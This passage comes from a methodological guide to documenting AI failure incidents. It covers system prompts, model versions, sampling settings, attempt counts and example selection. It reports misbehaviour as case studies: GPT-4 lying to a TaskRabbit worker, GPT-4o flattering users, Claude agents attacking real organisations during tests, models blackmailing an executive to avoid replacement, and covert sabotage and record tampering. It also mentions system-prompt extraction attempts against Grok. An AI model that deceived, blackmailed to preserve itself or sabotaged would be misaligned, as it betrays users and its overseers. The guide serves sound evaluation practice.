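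The author should also copy any custom instructions from the settings page into the report, or write that the field was empty. A user who once told a chatbot to be brutally honest, and then forgot, may post its insults in good faith as unprovoked.

If the chatbot has a memory feature, the author needs a copy of the entries saved at the time of the conversation, since the software may add or delete some later. Without that copy, readers could wrongly conclude that a chatbot obtained private information elsewhere when it mentions a divorce the user disclosed in an earlier chat. If the product can also search old chats, the report should state whether that feature was on.

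The report also needs the earlier messages in the same conversation. A death threat is an ordinary reply if the user set up a crime story thirty messages earlier. The conversation's length can matter too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of replies about suicide and self-harm over 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable. A reader who doesn't know that a bad reply came at turn 40 may wrongly expect to see it at turn 1.

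Files and retrieved text include anything the user uploaded or the software looked up. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". A screenshot of only the question and answer makes it seem that Grok chose a Nazi name unprompted. The search results show that it repeated a bad source, which is still a failure but needs a different remedy. The author should save the retrieved text as well as the web address, because pages change.

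Developers who build their own retrieval software have more to record. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "prompt card" that covers where the documents came from, how the software splits them into pieces and how closely a piece must match the question before the model receives it. If the software leaves out the one relevant paragraph, the model's answer can look like an unexplained fabrication.

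The report should list every tool available to the model, including those it did not use, and what it could do without asking permission. Suppose an agent deletes a folder. If the user had approved all deletions in advance, the agent may only have misjudged which files were needed. If the report omits that approval, readers may think the agent evaded a safeguard.

A report should give the name and version of the software around the model and include any text that software inserts. Some programs shorten long conversations to fit the model's input limit. If this removes the user's instruction never to send emails and the agent then sends one, the agent appears in the log to have disobeyed, although the instruction was no longer in the model's input.

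The author should record everything a person did during the run, including hints, edited messages, approvals, restarts and clicks on the model's behalf. If the report omits this help, the model appears to have acted alone, and a person's mistake appears to be the model's.

### When the author cannot see the prompt

Many users cannot obtain the system prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none for their leading systems as of November 2025. Anthropic and xAI had published prompts, but Anthropic's omitted the descriptions of the tools the model could use.

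An author in this position should write "not known" and add any details that would help someone with access find the answer. For example, "System prompt: not known; the company does not publish it. iPhone app, 3 March 2026, 14:10 GMT. Custom instructions empty, memory off." The company can use the date and time to look up which prompt was live.

A model's response to a request for its system prompt is weak evidence of what the prompt contains. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, to show its system prompt. It replied that it couldn't, and answered "Yes" when asked whether it had explicit instructions to keep the prompt secret. Willison later added, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the apparent concealment might have been the website failing to display the prompt's formatting tags. When another user extracted some text, Willison noted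 that it might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web. An author can include an extracted prompt in the report, labelled as the model's output.

Authors can also repeat the conversation through an API, where they supply the instructions themselves. If the failure recurs with no system prompt, it did not depend on the hidden one. If it does not recur, the hidden prompt may explain the difference, but so may chance or a different version of the model.

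### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In some cases users had not prompted it to do so, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May, when an unauthorised change to the prompt caused an earlier incident, as Neowin (2025) reported. Journalists therefore had a text to examine. Two days after the posts, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, drew attention to a recent addition that told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". It was a reasonable suspicion, but when xAI published its explanation, the company blamed other lines.

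xAI explained that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated code that prepares the input for Grok's account on X. The update mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions. The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the company's full statement, including all eleven instructions. Several are innocuous, such as one to reply in the language of the post.

Staff noticed the posts the next morning and ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to check whether the behaviour changes. xAI identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to the company, these lines led Grok to put engaging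 the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

xAI switched off the account at 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update, and deleted the added instructions. It then simulated the threads that had triggered the posts to confirm that the problem was gone.

This is a good example of how to trace a failure. Outsiders could not have done it, because they had neither the added instructions nor the code. A screenshot of Grok's reply was not enough, because the posts above it in the thread were also part of the input. But xAI gave no figures, so readers do not know how often the simulated threads produced hateful replies with each line present or absent, or whether any one line was sufficient. xAI also did not mention the line about politically incorrect claims in its statement, so readers cannot tell whether that line contributed.

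xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Its ablations cannot establish that, because they can only show that Grok misbehaved with certain instructions and stopped without them. Another model given the same instructions might have refused to praise Hitler, and xAI would have had to test other models to find out.

Willison noticed that the line about offending people was not in the history of xAI's published prompts. A company's published prompt is therefore not proof of what the model received. An author who relies on one should give the date of the copy and add that nobody has confirmed it was in use.

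The wording varies slightly even within the company's statement. The list has "You tell like it is", which becomes "You tell it like it is" in the analysis. The analysis also quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", which is not in the list. These differences probably do not matter here, but anyone repeating the tests should be able to copy the exact text.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

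OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and tests, included an "illustrative example" from a test by outside evaluators at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). GPT-4 contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

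The evaluators later published most of the log, with commentary, as ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. The two accounts differ mainly in how much people helped:

| Part of the episode | System card | Evaluators' later account |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a person | The model messages a worker | The prompt told the model to hire a human and supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card |
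| Using the website | Not described | A researcher did the clicking and typing that the model requested, and described the pages to it in text |
| Asking the worker to solve the CAPTCHA | The model's own action | A researcher replaced one step of the model's reasoning with a hint to use the worker |
| The lie | The model's reasoning and reply | The same, with no human edit |
| Outcome | The worker provides the results | The last CAPTCHA timed out and the researcher ended the run |

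The hint came when GPT-4 was stuck. The worker had created an account for it on a CAPTCHA-solving service, but the login page also had a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to delegate this to "another instance of myself", which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher deleted that plan and wrote that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and received an answer, but a second puzzle appeared. The worker then asked the question about robots.

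The fuller account still supports the finding that GPT-4 lied. It reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it chose the excuse itself. The published instructions did not tell it to lie, though giving it the name Mary Brown was a nudge towards posing as a person. ARC Evals withheld the wording of the initial prompt, so readers cannot rule out a stronger nudge there.

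The impression that GPT-4 thought of hiring someone and managed it alone is wrong. OpenAI did mention that the model reasoned aloud because it had been told to, as the steps reprinted by Boing Boing (2023) show. The card also reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources autonomously. But the example did not mention the browser or the hint, and the short version spread without them. The entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes GPT-4 contacting the worker and posing as a visually impaired person but does not mention human help.

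The evaluators had a sensible reason for helping: they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. The system card could have disclosed the help in one more sentence: "A researcher operated the browser and gave the model one hint." Their later account is a good example for other authors because it marks the human-written step in a different colour where it occurred and describes the plan that step replaced.

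### When an excerpt is enough

Few readers will finish a log of several hundred messages, so authors usually have to quote from it. An excerpt is acceptable if readers can see where it came from and consult the rest.

On 14 February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot told Roose that it loved him and insisted that his spouse did not. Two days later the newspaper published the transcript and Roose's account, as Fortune (2023) and Fox News reported.

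Many people saw only the most alarming lines, such as those about stealing nuclear codes. Roose had asked whether the chatbot had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the parts of ourselves that we suppress, and it described what such a self would feel if it had one. Mollman (2023) reports that Roose also admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. When a quotation omits the question, readers can mistake a hypothetical answer for a confession.

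The position of the passages was also informative. Morrin and colleagues point out that the material that crossed boundaries came late in the conversation. In a blog post from the same week, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing could "be prompted/provoked" into responses outside its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*.

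Roose's conversation was both long and provocative, so the transcript alone is not enough to separate the two effects. Someone with access to the same version of the chatbot could have tested the effect of length by asking about the shadow self at the start of some chats and after 15 harmless questions in others. Readers of an excerpt that did not say when the passage occurred would have little reason to think of that comparison.

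An author who quotes part of a conversation should therefore:

- mark every cut and its length, for example "[9 messages omitted]"
- number each quoted message and give the total, for example "message 61 of 84, 95 minutes in"
- include the user's message that the reply answered
- include the first sign of the behaviour and any refusal or warning before it
- put the whole conversation in an appendix or public archive, with private or dangerous text redacted

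Joining two replies without a mark is a cut as well, even if every word is genuine.

A complete chat transcript can still leave out part of the model's input. 404 Media later described hidden instructions that Microsoft had given Bing, including orders to keep its answers short and to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people. A report on Roose's conversation with Bing would need to record those instructions in a separate entry and mark as "not known" any that Microsoft had not confirmed.

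## Reporting the model version and sampling settings

Two people can send the same text to "ChatGPT" and get answers from different models. A failure report therefore has to identify the model that replied and give its sampling settings, along with the full input.

### Why a product name is not a version

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered versioned identifiers through their APIs. Seven also ran a comparable chatbot, but none of the seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. Some products use a router, software that picks a model for each request, but none of the nine disclosed routing decisions in its API responses.

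An API name can be just as vague if it is an alias, a short name that the company points at whichever version it currently recommends. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Only two of the nine companies publish a list of which version each alias stands for. Readers also can't assume that a name without a date is an alias, because Anthropic's newer fixed identifiers contain no date.

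Even a safety report can leave the model version unclear. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated versions that API customers use. *Silent Updates* may have missed some disclosures because one person did the scoring from public documents, although a co-author checked the evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

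On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an update, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

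The name stayed the same throughout:

| Date in 2025 | What answered as GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version, or the update for a small number of users in a test |
| 24 to 25 April | Either version, during the rollout |
| 26 April to late 27 April | The update |
| Late 27 April to the rollback | The update with a changed system prompt |
| 28 to about 29 April | Either version, during the rollback |
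| After the rollback | The earlier version |

A user who received extravagant praise on 26 April and asked again on 30 April might have got a measured reply and dismissed the first as a fluke. The label "GPT-4o" is not enough to explain the difference, but a reader who also has the date can work out what happened. The doctors in the bromide case had even less information and had to infer "ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0" from the timing.

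OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Its routine tests and the trial with users had gone well, but it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It launched the update although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

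OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no measurements of what each change did. An author whose transcript from that weekend shows the model flattering a user can reasonably attribute the flattery to the update, but not to the thumbs-up ratings in particular.

OpenAI also admitted that it "didn't proactively announce" the update, because it had expected the effect to be subtle. Users therefore had no notice to write down the date, which is why authors should record it every time.

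### What to record

An author who used an API should copy these details from the request and the response:

- **Model identifier:** the exact name in the request and the one in the response, which may differ if the first was an alias
- **Provider and route:** the company that ran the model and the means of access, since Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not
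- **Date and time:** with the time zone
- **Reasoning setting:** on or off, and the level of effort
- **Sampling parameters:** temperature, seed and any others, with a note of whether the provider accepted them
- **Output limit:** the maximum length, and whether the reply reached it, because a reply that stops early may have lost a warning

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, shows why several of these details matter. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, and sent each the same 70 requests five times a day for two days. Each request asked the model to judge whether documents showed that a medical device met a requirement, and to reply with a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quotations.

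Within a day, Claude Haiku 4.5's replies varied on 31 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's API but on only 2 through Amazon's Bedrock service. Suzuki detected no such difference between routes for the other six models. When Suzuki turned off reasoning in OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, its label changed on 42 requests through OpenAI's API, up from 14. Across both routes, 53 of its 1,400 replies with reasoning off reached the output limit without a usable answer.

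Many current models don't let users adjust the temperature. Of the 14 combinations of model and route, eight rejected a request for temperature zero. The four Google combinations accepted the setting but, according to the company's documentation, ignored it. The correct entry for those four is "temperature 0 requested; ignored by provider", not "temperature 0".

Consumer apps show few of these details. The author should copy the model's name exactly as the app displays it and write "not shown" for the rest. An entry might read, "Model menu: GPT-4o; exact version not shown. ChatGPT website, Plus account, 26 April 2025, 09:40 BST. Reasoning setting, temperature and output limit: not shown." The author should not fill the gaps with default values from the API's documentation, because the app may use different ones.

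### What temperature changes

Suppose that a user asks what to use instead of table salt, and that the model's next word could be one of three. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. These invented figures show what other temperatures would do:

| Next word | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbs | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Potassium | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
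| Bromide | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

These figures come from raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power of 1 ÷ temperature, then dividing each result by their total so that they add up to 100% again. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These total 0.46, so bromide's share is 0.01 ÷ 0.46, or about 2%. At temperature 2 the power is one half, which means taking square roots. Temperature 0 is a special case in which the software picks the most probable word.

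The dangerous word would therefore appear about once in 46 runs at temperature 0.5 and once in 5 at temperature 2. Someone checking the report at temperature zero would expect "herbs" every time and might conclude that the failure could not happen. If the dangerous word had been the most probable one, lowering the temperature would have made it more common.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

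Replies can vary even at temperature zero because other users' requests affect the rounding on a shared server, as Thinking Machines found with its question about Richard Feynman. In Suzuki's newer results, Claude Haiku 4.5 also varied at temperature zero. Run without reasoning through Anthropic's API, it changed its label on 4 of the 70 requests within a day. None of the 14 combinations returned identical output for every request, and 12 changed at least one label, but most of them were not running at temperature zero.

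Suzuki also ran Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights, on a private server that received requests from eight senders at once. With software that kept other requests from affecting the rounding, all 350 replies matched those from an earlier run. Without it, the replies varied on 58 of the 70 requests, and the label varied on 5. Running with the software took 18% longer. Suzuki works for a company that sells a system of this kind, so an outside replication would be welcome, but the finding matches that of Thinking Machines.

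Such software does not remove every difference. When Suzuki moved the whole document-assessment system to another model of graphics processor, 34 of 776 labels changed. An author who runs a model privately should therefore record the hardware too. Setting a seed does not remove these differences either because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it fixes the random draws but not the rounding.

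*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above zero, these numerical differences matter most for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for tokens near 0 or 1. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, they are a particular problem in reasoning models, where a tiny difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. A failure near the end of a long agent run may be hard to reproduce even if every setting is correct.

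### When a rerun does not show the failure

A failed reproduction does not show that the original transcript was false. The model may have changed, the second person may have used a different route or setting, or the failure may be uncommon. Suzuki calculates that after five identical runs, the chance that another run will differ could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, a failure that occurs in 20% of runs has about a 33% chance of not appearing in five reruns.

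Reruns should also cover more than one day, because a model's labels can be stable within a day and still change between days. For every request, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day. But the label changed between the first and second days for one request through one route and for two through the other, although the model identifier stayed the same.

People who report that they couldn't reproduce a failure should give the same details as the original author. "I tried it and it was fine" is no more informative than an undated screenshot. If the second person used the same identifier, route and settings two days later and saw no failure in 50 runs, the failure is probably rare, or it depended on something nobody recorded.

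### What the "Frontier Lag" audit found

Researchers often omit these details as well. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept the 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used an AI model to extract information from the abstracts and from the 4,766 full texts they could obtain.

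Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether that mode was on. Of the full texts that the researchers could assess, 1.2% reported every applicable configuration detail.

The audit's main question was how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available at the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, though one takes only seconds to write, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but the size of the lag is clearly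 uncertain, partly because of the missing dates.

Gringras and Salahshoor counted papers that named only "ChatGPT" as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. By that rule, 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 had tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of those named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others could have used a later model. When they instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median gap fell to 9.01 points.

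They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. A failure report titled "AI recommends poison" would have the same fault, so its title should name the model.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test what a model can do:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Identification | 1. Exact model identifier; 2. Provider and access method; 3. Date of access or testing |
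| Choice of model | 4. The model's tier within its family, and why the authors chose it; 5. Whether the claim concerns the best available AI, AI in ordinary use or one tier; 6. What the model was compared with |
| Configuration | 7. Reasoning mode; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Surrounding software and number of turns; 11. Prompting strategy |
| Evaluation | 12. Sampling parameters and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusions match the evidence |

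Much of this overlaps with GUIDE-LLM and CHART, but under VERSIO-AI journals would also reject some papers without review. *Frontier Lag* proposes rejecting papers that fail item 1, item 5 or, for models with a reasoning mode, item 7. The checklist's separate specification lists items 1 and 3 instead. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules. The checklist is still open for comment, and they have not tested whether it improves papers.

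Items 1 and 3 suit failure reports better than item 5, which prevents exaggerated claims about capability that writers have less reason to make when reporting one incident. Item 1 needs an exception because users of consumer apps cannot see the exact version, so applying it strictly would exclude almost every report from those apps. An editor should accept "not shown" if the author gives the displayed name, the route and the time, but should send back a report that identifies the model only as "ChatGPT".

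### Before the model disappears

Outsiders had only a few days to rerun a conversation on the GPT-4o update before OpenAI withdrew it. Versions with their own identifiers usually last longer, but providers retire them on a few months' notice. European rules require makers of medical devices to keep their technical documents for at least ten years. A company that used a hosted model to assess those documents probably couldn't run it again for most of that time.

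After a developer retires a model, another provider may keep it available a little longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. It is worth rerunning the test through the other provider and recording the change. If the model has public weights, the author can archive them with the software. The hosting company Replicate goes further than most by labelling each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeping old versions available.

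For other models, only saved output will eventually remain. The author should save the complete reply and the raw API response on the day of the failure, then promptly rerun the request through the same route and save those replies too. Suzuki points out that a stored output cannot show that the system still produces it, so an independent person should repeat the test while the model is available. The report should also give any announced retirement date, so that readers know how long they have to repeat the test. After that date, they can try the same prompt on a newer model, but the result will be evidence only about that model.

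## Reporting the number of attempts and how the example was chosen

Besides the prompts, model version and settings, a failure report should give the number of attempts and explain why the author picked this transcript.

### How repetition turns up rare failures

Suppose that a prompt makes a model fail with probability p on each attempt. An attempt goes well with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is:

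1 − (1 − p)^n

If the model fails in 0.5% of attempts, the chance that 200 attempts all go well is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The other 63% of the time, the author ends up with at least one failure to publish, from a model that behaves properly 199 times in 200. The table gives the chance of at least one failure at other rates:

| Failure rate | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
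| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Attempts are independent if none of them affects another. Ten separate chats are usually independent, but ten replies within one chat are not, because each reply becomes part of the input to the next.

### What one failure can establish

Readers have to infer the failure rate from the number of failures. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, the chance of seeing at least this many failures would be only 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of seeing this many or fewer would be only 2.5%.

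If a model fails in its only attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because a model with that failure rate would fail a single attempt 2.5% of the time, which is the cutoff for each end of the interval. The upper end is 100% because a model that always fails would have given the same result.

For one failure in 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.01% to about 2.8%. The lower end comes from solving 1 − (1 − p)^200 = 0.025. A transcript published on its own is compatible with a model that fails in every chat, but if readers also know that the other 199 attempts had no failure, a rate much above 2.8% becomes implausible.

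If none of n attempts failed, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate. The limit is the failure rate p at which n attempts would have a 5% chance of all succeeding, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An author who saw no failures in 200 attempts can write that the failure rate is probably below about 1.5%, but not that the failure never happens.

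Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, show how easily people can misread such small counts. They gave a language model 128 tries at each of a set of competition maths problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they tested the same unchanged model again, it solved 7 of the 25, each exactly once in 128 tries. Likewise, someone who sees no failures in 128 runs before an update and one in 128 afterwards has no good reason to think the update caused the failure.

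### Stopping at the first failure

Many people run a prompt until something goes wrong, take a screenshot and stop. Anyone who does this for long enough will get a failure, however rare failures are.

The count is also misleading if readers assume that the author chose it in advance, when in fact the author stopped at the first failure. At a true rate of 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that the first failure comes within 50 attempts. An author who then reports one failure in 50 or fewer attempts overstates the rate at least fourfold. If many authors each stopped at their first failure and divided one by their number of attempts, their estimates would average 2.7%, more than five times the true rate.

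Stopping early also changes the confidence interval. If the author stops at the first failure, on attempt 200, the upper end is about 1.8% instead of 2.8%. The 1.8% is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 199 clean runs in a row.

The author should disclose the stopping rule, as in "We ran the prompt until it failed, which happened on attempt 37." Better still, the author can run the prompt a fixed number of times after the first failure and estimate the failure rate from those new runs alone.

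### What counts as an attempt

Since an attempt is any run that could have produced the reported failure, the count should include:

- runs of prompt drafts that the author later discarded
- every press of the button that regenerates a reply
- runs by colleagues who were helping to look
- runs in which the model refused or a filter stopped it, since these are ways of not failing

Runs that crashed before the model had a chance to fail belong on a separate line, and so do runs on other models.

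Counting too many runs when calculating a failure rate is also a mistake. In a later assessment of the incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during tests, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed this incident, so the company widened the search to about 481 million. It would be wrong to report the failure rate as seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, because the wider set included training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access.

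The unit of counting also matters. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts by agents based on nine models at 71 hacking exercises, or ten attempts per agent at each exercise. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts. Several others wrote that the task was impossible, or words to that effect, in about 30% of their messages. The 30% figure cannot be read as a share of attempts, because an agent that gets stuck and repeats itself 50 times adds 50 messages but only one attempt.

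### Failures per prompt and failures per search

Suppose that an author writes 20 drafts of a prompt and runs each one 10 times. The first 19 drafts produce no failures and the last produces six. "Six in 10" and "six in 200" are both correct, but they answer different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often did the final prompt produce the failure? | 6 in 10 |
| How often did the model fail during the whole search? | 6 in 200 |
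| How many wordings did the author try? | 20 |
| How often will ordinary users see this failure? | Unknown |

If an author runs 20 drafts of a prompt 10 times each and gets six failures, all from the last draft, the report should include both the rate for that draft and the total number of attempts. Reporting only "six in 10" hides how much work it took to find the prompt, while reporting only "six in 200" makes a prompt that usually causes the failure look almost harmless. If all 20 drafts were equally risky, the six failures would almost never all come from the same one, so something about the last wording matters, and comparing it with the nineteenth draft might show what.

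### Separate the search from the test

Even "six in 10" may be too high, because the author chose that draft after seeing its results. If 20 drafts each have a true failure rate of 10% and are run 10 times each, there is a 77% chance that at least one will fail three or more times. An author who publishes that draft with its original count will report a failure rate of at least 30% for a prompt that is no worse than the other 19.

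The remedy is to stop editing the prompt, decide how many new runs to do, and report them all. The entry might read: "Search: 20 drafts, 10 runs each, 6 failures, all with draft 20. Test: draft 20 unchanged, 50 new runs, 22 failures (44%; 95% interval 30% to 59%)." The test result gives the better estimate of how often this prompt fails.

New runs can also show that good behaviour was a fluke. In one of the Claude incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points within that transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, and the company concluded that the original ending may have been lucky.

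### How to word the selection

Words such as "example" and "illustrative" do not tell readers how the author chose a transcript. These sentences do, and authors can adapt them:

| How the author chose | Model wording |
|---|---|
| At random | "We numbered the 22 failures in the 50 test runs and used a random number generator to pick this one." |
| As typical | "In 17 of the 22 failures the agent deleted files and then reported success, as it does here. Of those 17, this transcript is the one of median length." |
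| As the worst found | "This is the most serious of 22 failures in 50 runs. In the other 21, the agent asked for confirmation before it deleted anything." |
| Unknown number of attempts | "The user remembers asking 'a few times' and has deleted the other chats. This transcript shows that the failure happened once. It gives no rate." |

An author who picks a transcript at random should say what it was drawn from, since a random failure is very different from a random run. An author who calls a transcript typical should give a criterion that someone else could apply. Choosing the worst case is legitimate, and often sensible when the harm is severe, as long as the author describes what the other cases were like.

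If the author knows only the minimum number of attempts, "at least 12 attempts" is more useful than "unknown". The number is nearly always unknown for a screenshot from social media, because people who saw nothing odd did not post. In that case, the author should leave the failure rate blank instead of writing "one in one".

### Anthropic's blackmail study

The best-known dispute about attempts concerns a test in which AI models blackmailed a fictional employee. Anthropic first described the test in the system card for Claude 4. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The system prompt also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, according to the passage Willison quotes. Even when the emails stated that the replacement shared the model's values, Claude Opus 4 attempted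 blackmail in 84% of runs. Quartz reported Anthropic's caveat that it had designed the scenario to leave the model no other options.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Fortune, 2025). Willison noted in a post of the same title that Anthropic emphasised the problem was not unique to its models. In the version used to compare companies, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

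In a post reprinted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, wrote that the team went through "hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude" while developing the scenario. They made the chief executive unreachable, had other employees try and fail to change the executive's mind, and set an imminent deadline for the model's replacement. Lynch wrote that each detail mattered in steering the models towards harm as their only option. The team had tuned the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was surprised when they also worked, unchanged, on models from four other companies.

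Divided into search and test, the disclosure looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Search | Hundreds of prompts, tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Lynch's post gives no exact number, runs per prompt or failures |
| Test | Finished scenario, 100 runs per model |
| Examples in Lynch's post | Claude emails the executive's wife about the affair; Gemini forwards the evidence to all staff |
| How Lynch chose them | As creative alternatives to direct blackmail; no count for either |

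The last two rows don't give counts. This is a small fault, but it matters to anyone who repeats the stories, because they can't tell whether Gemini emailed the whole company once or 40 times.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, later objected that the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times", according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. Sacks called the study irresponsible and argued that the models were following instructions. Anthropic's announcement, which Zvi reprinted in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, called them harmless business instructions.

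Sacks is right that any account of the study should describe the search. A scenario that took hundreds of drafts to build is poor evidence of what models do in an ordinary office. But the search cannot explain the failure rates. Two hundred drafts might produce one failure by chance, but chance would not make another company's model fail in 80 of 100 new runs of the same text. An artificial scenario can still be worth running, as the blog post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues. An exact count of the drafts would also help readers judge how hard the behaviour was to produce.

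The rate also depended on whether the model treated the scenario as real. Lynch reports that Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. A model's stated conclusion is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour, but the gap is large enough that a single overall percentage could mislead.

### What the 2026 follow-up disclosed

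Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, handled selection much better. They explain that they searched deliberately for failures and open each section with the clearest transcript they found. They chose the main examples from transcripts in which the model did not mention being in a test. For most of the scenarios they then ran a fixed version 20 times per model, and they released all the transcripts. Their featured examples compare with their counts as follows:

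| Featured transcript | What the researchers counted | Result for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disables an experiment it had objected to | Covert sabotage | 11 of 20 runs |
| GPT-5.5 helps a company founder hide a payment to himself | Tampering with company records | 13 of 20 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview gives a label that contradicts its own reasoning | Wrong labels | 77 of 90 calls |
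| Claude Opus 4.5 coaches an employee to take safety concerns outside the company | The model itself disclosing confidential information | 0 of 20 runs |

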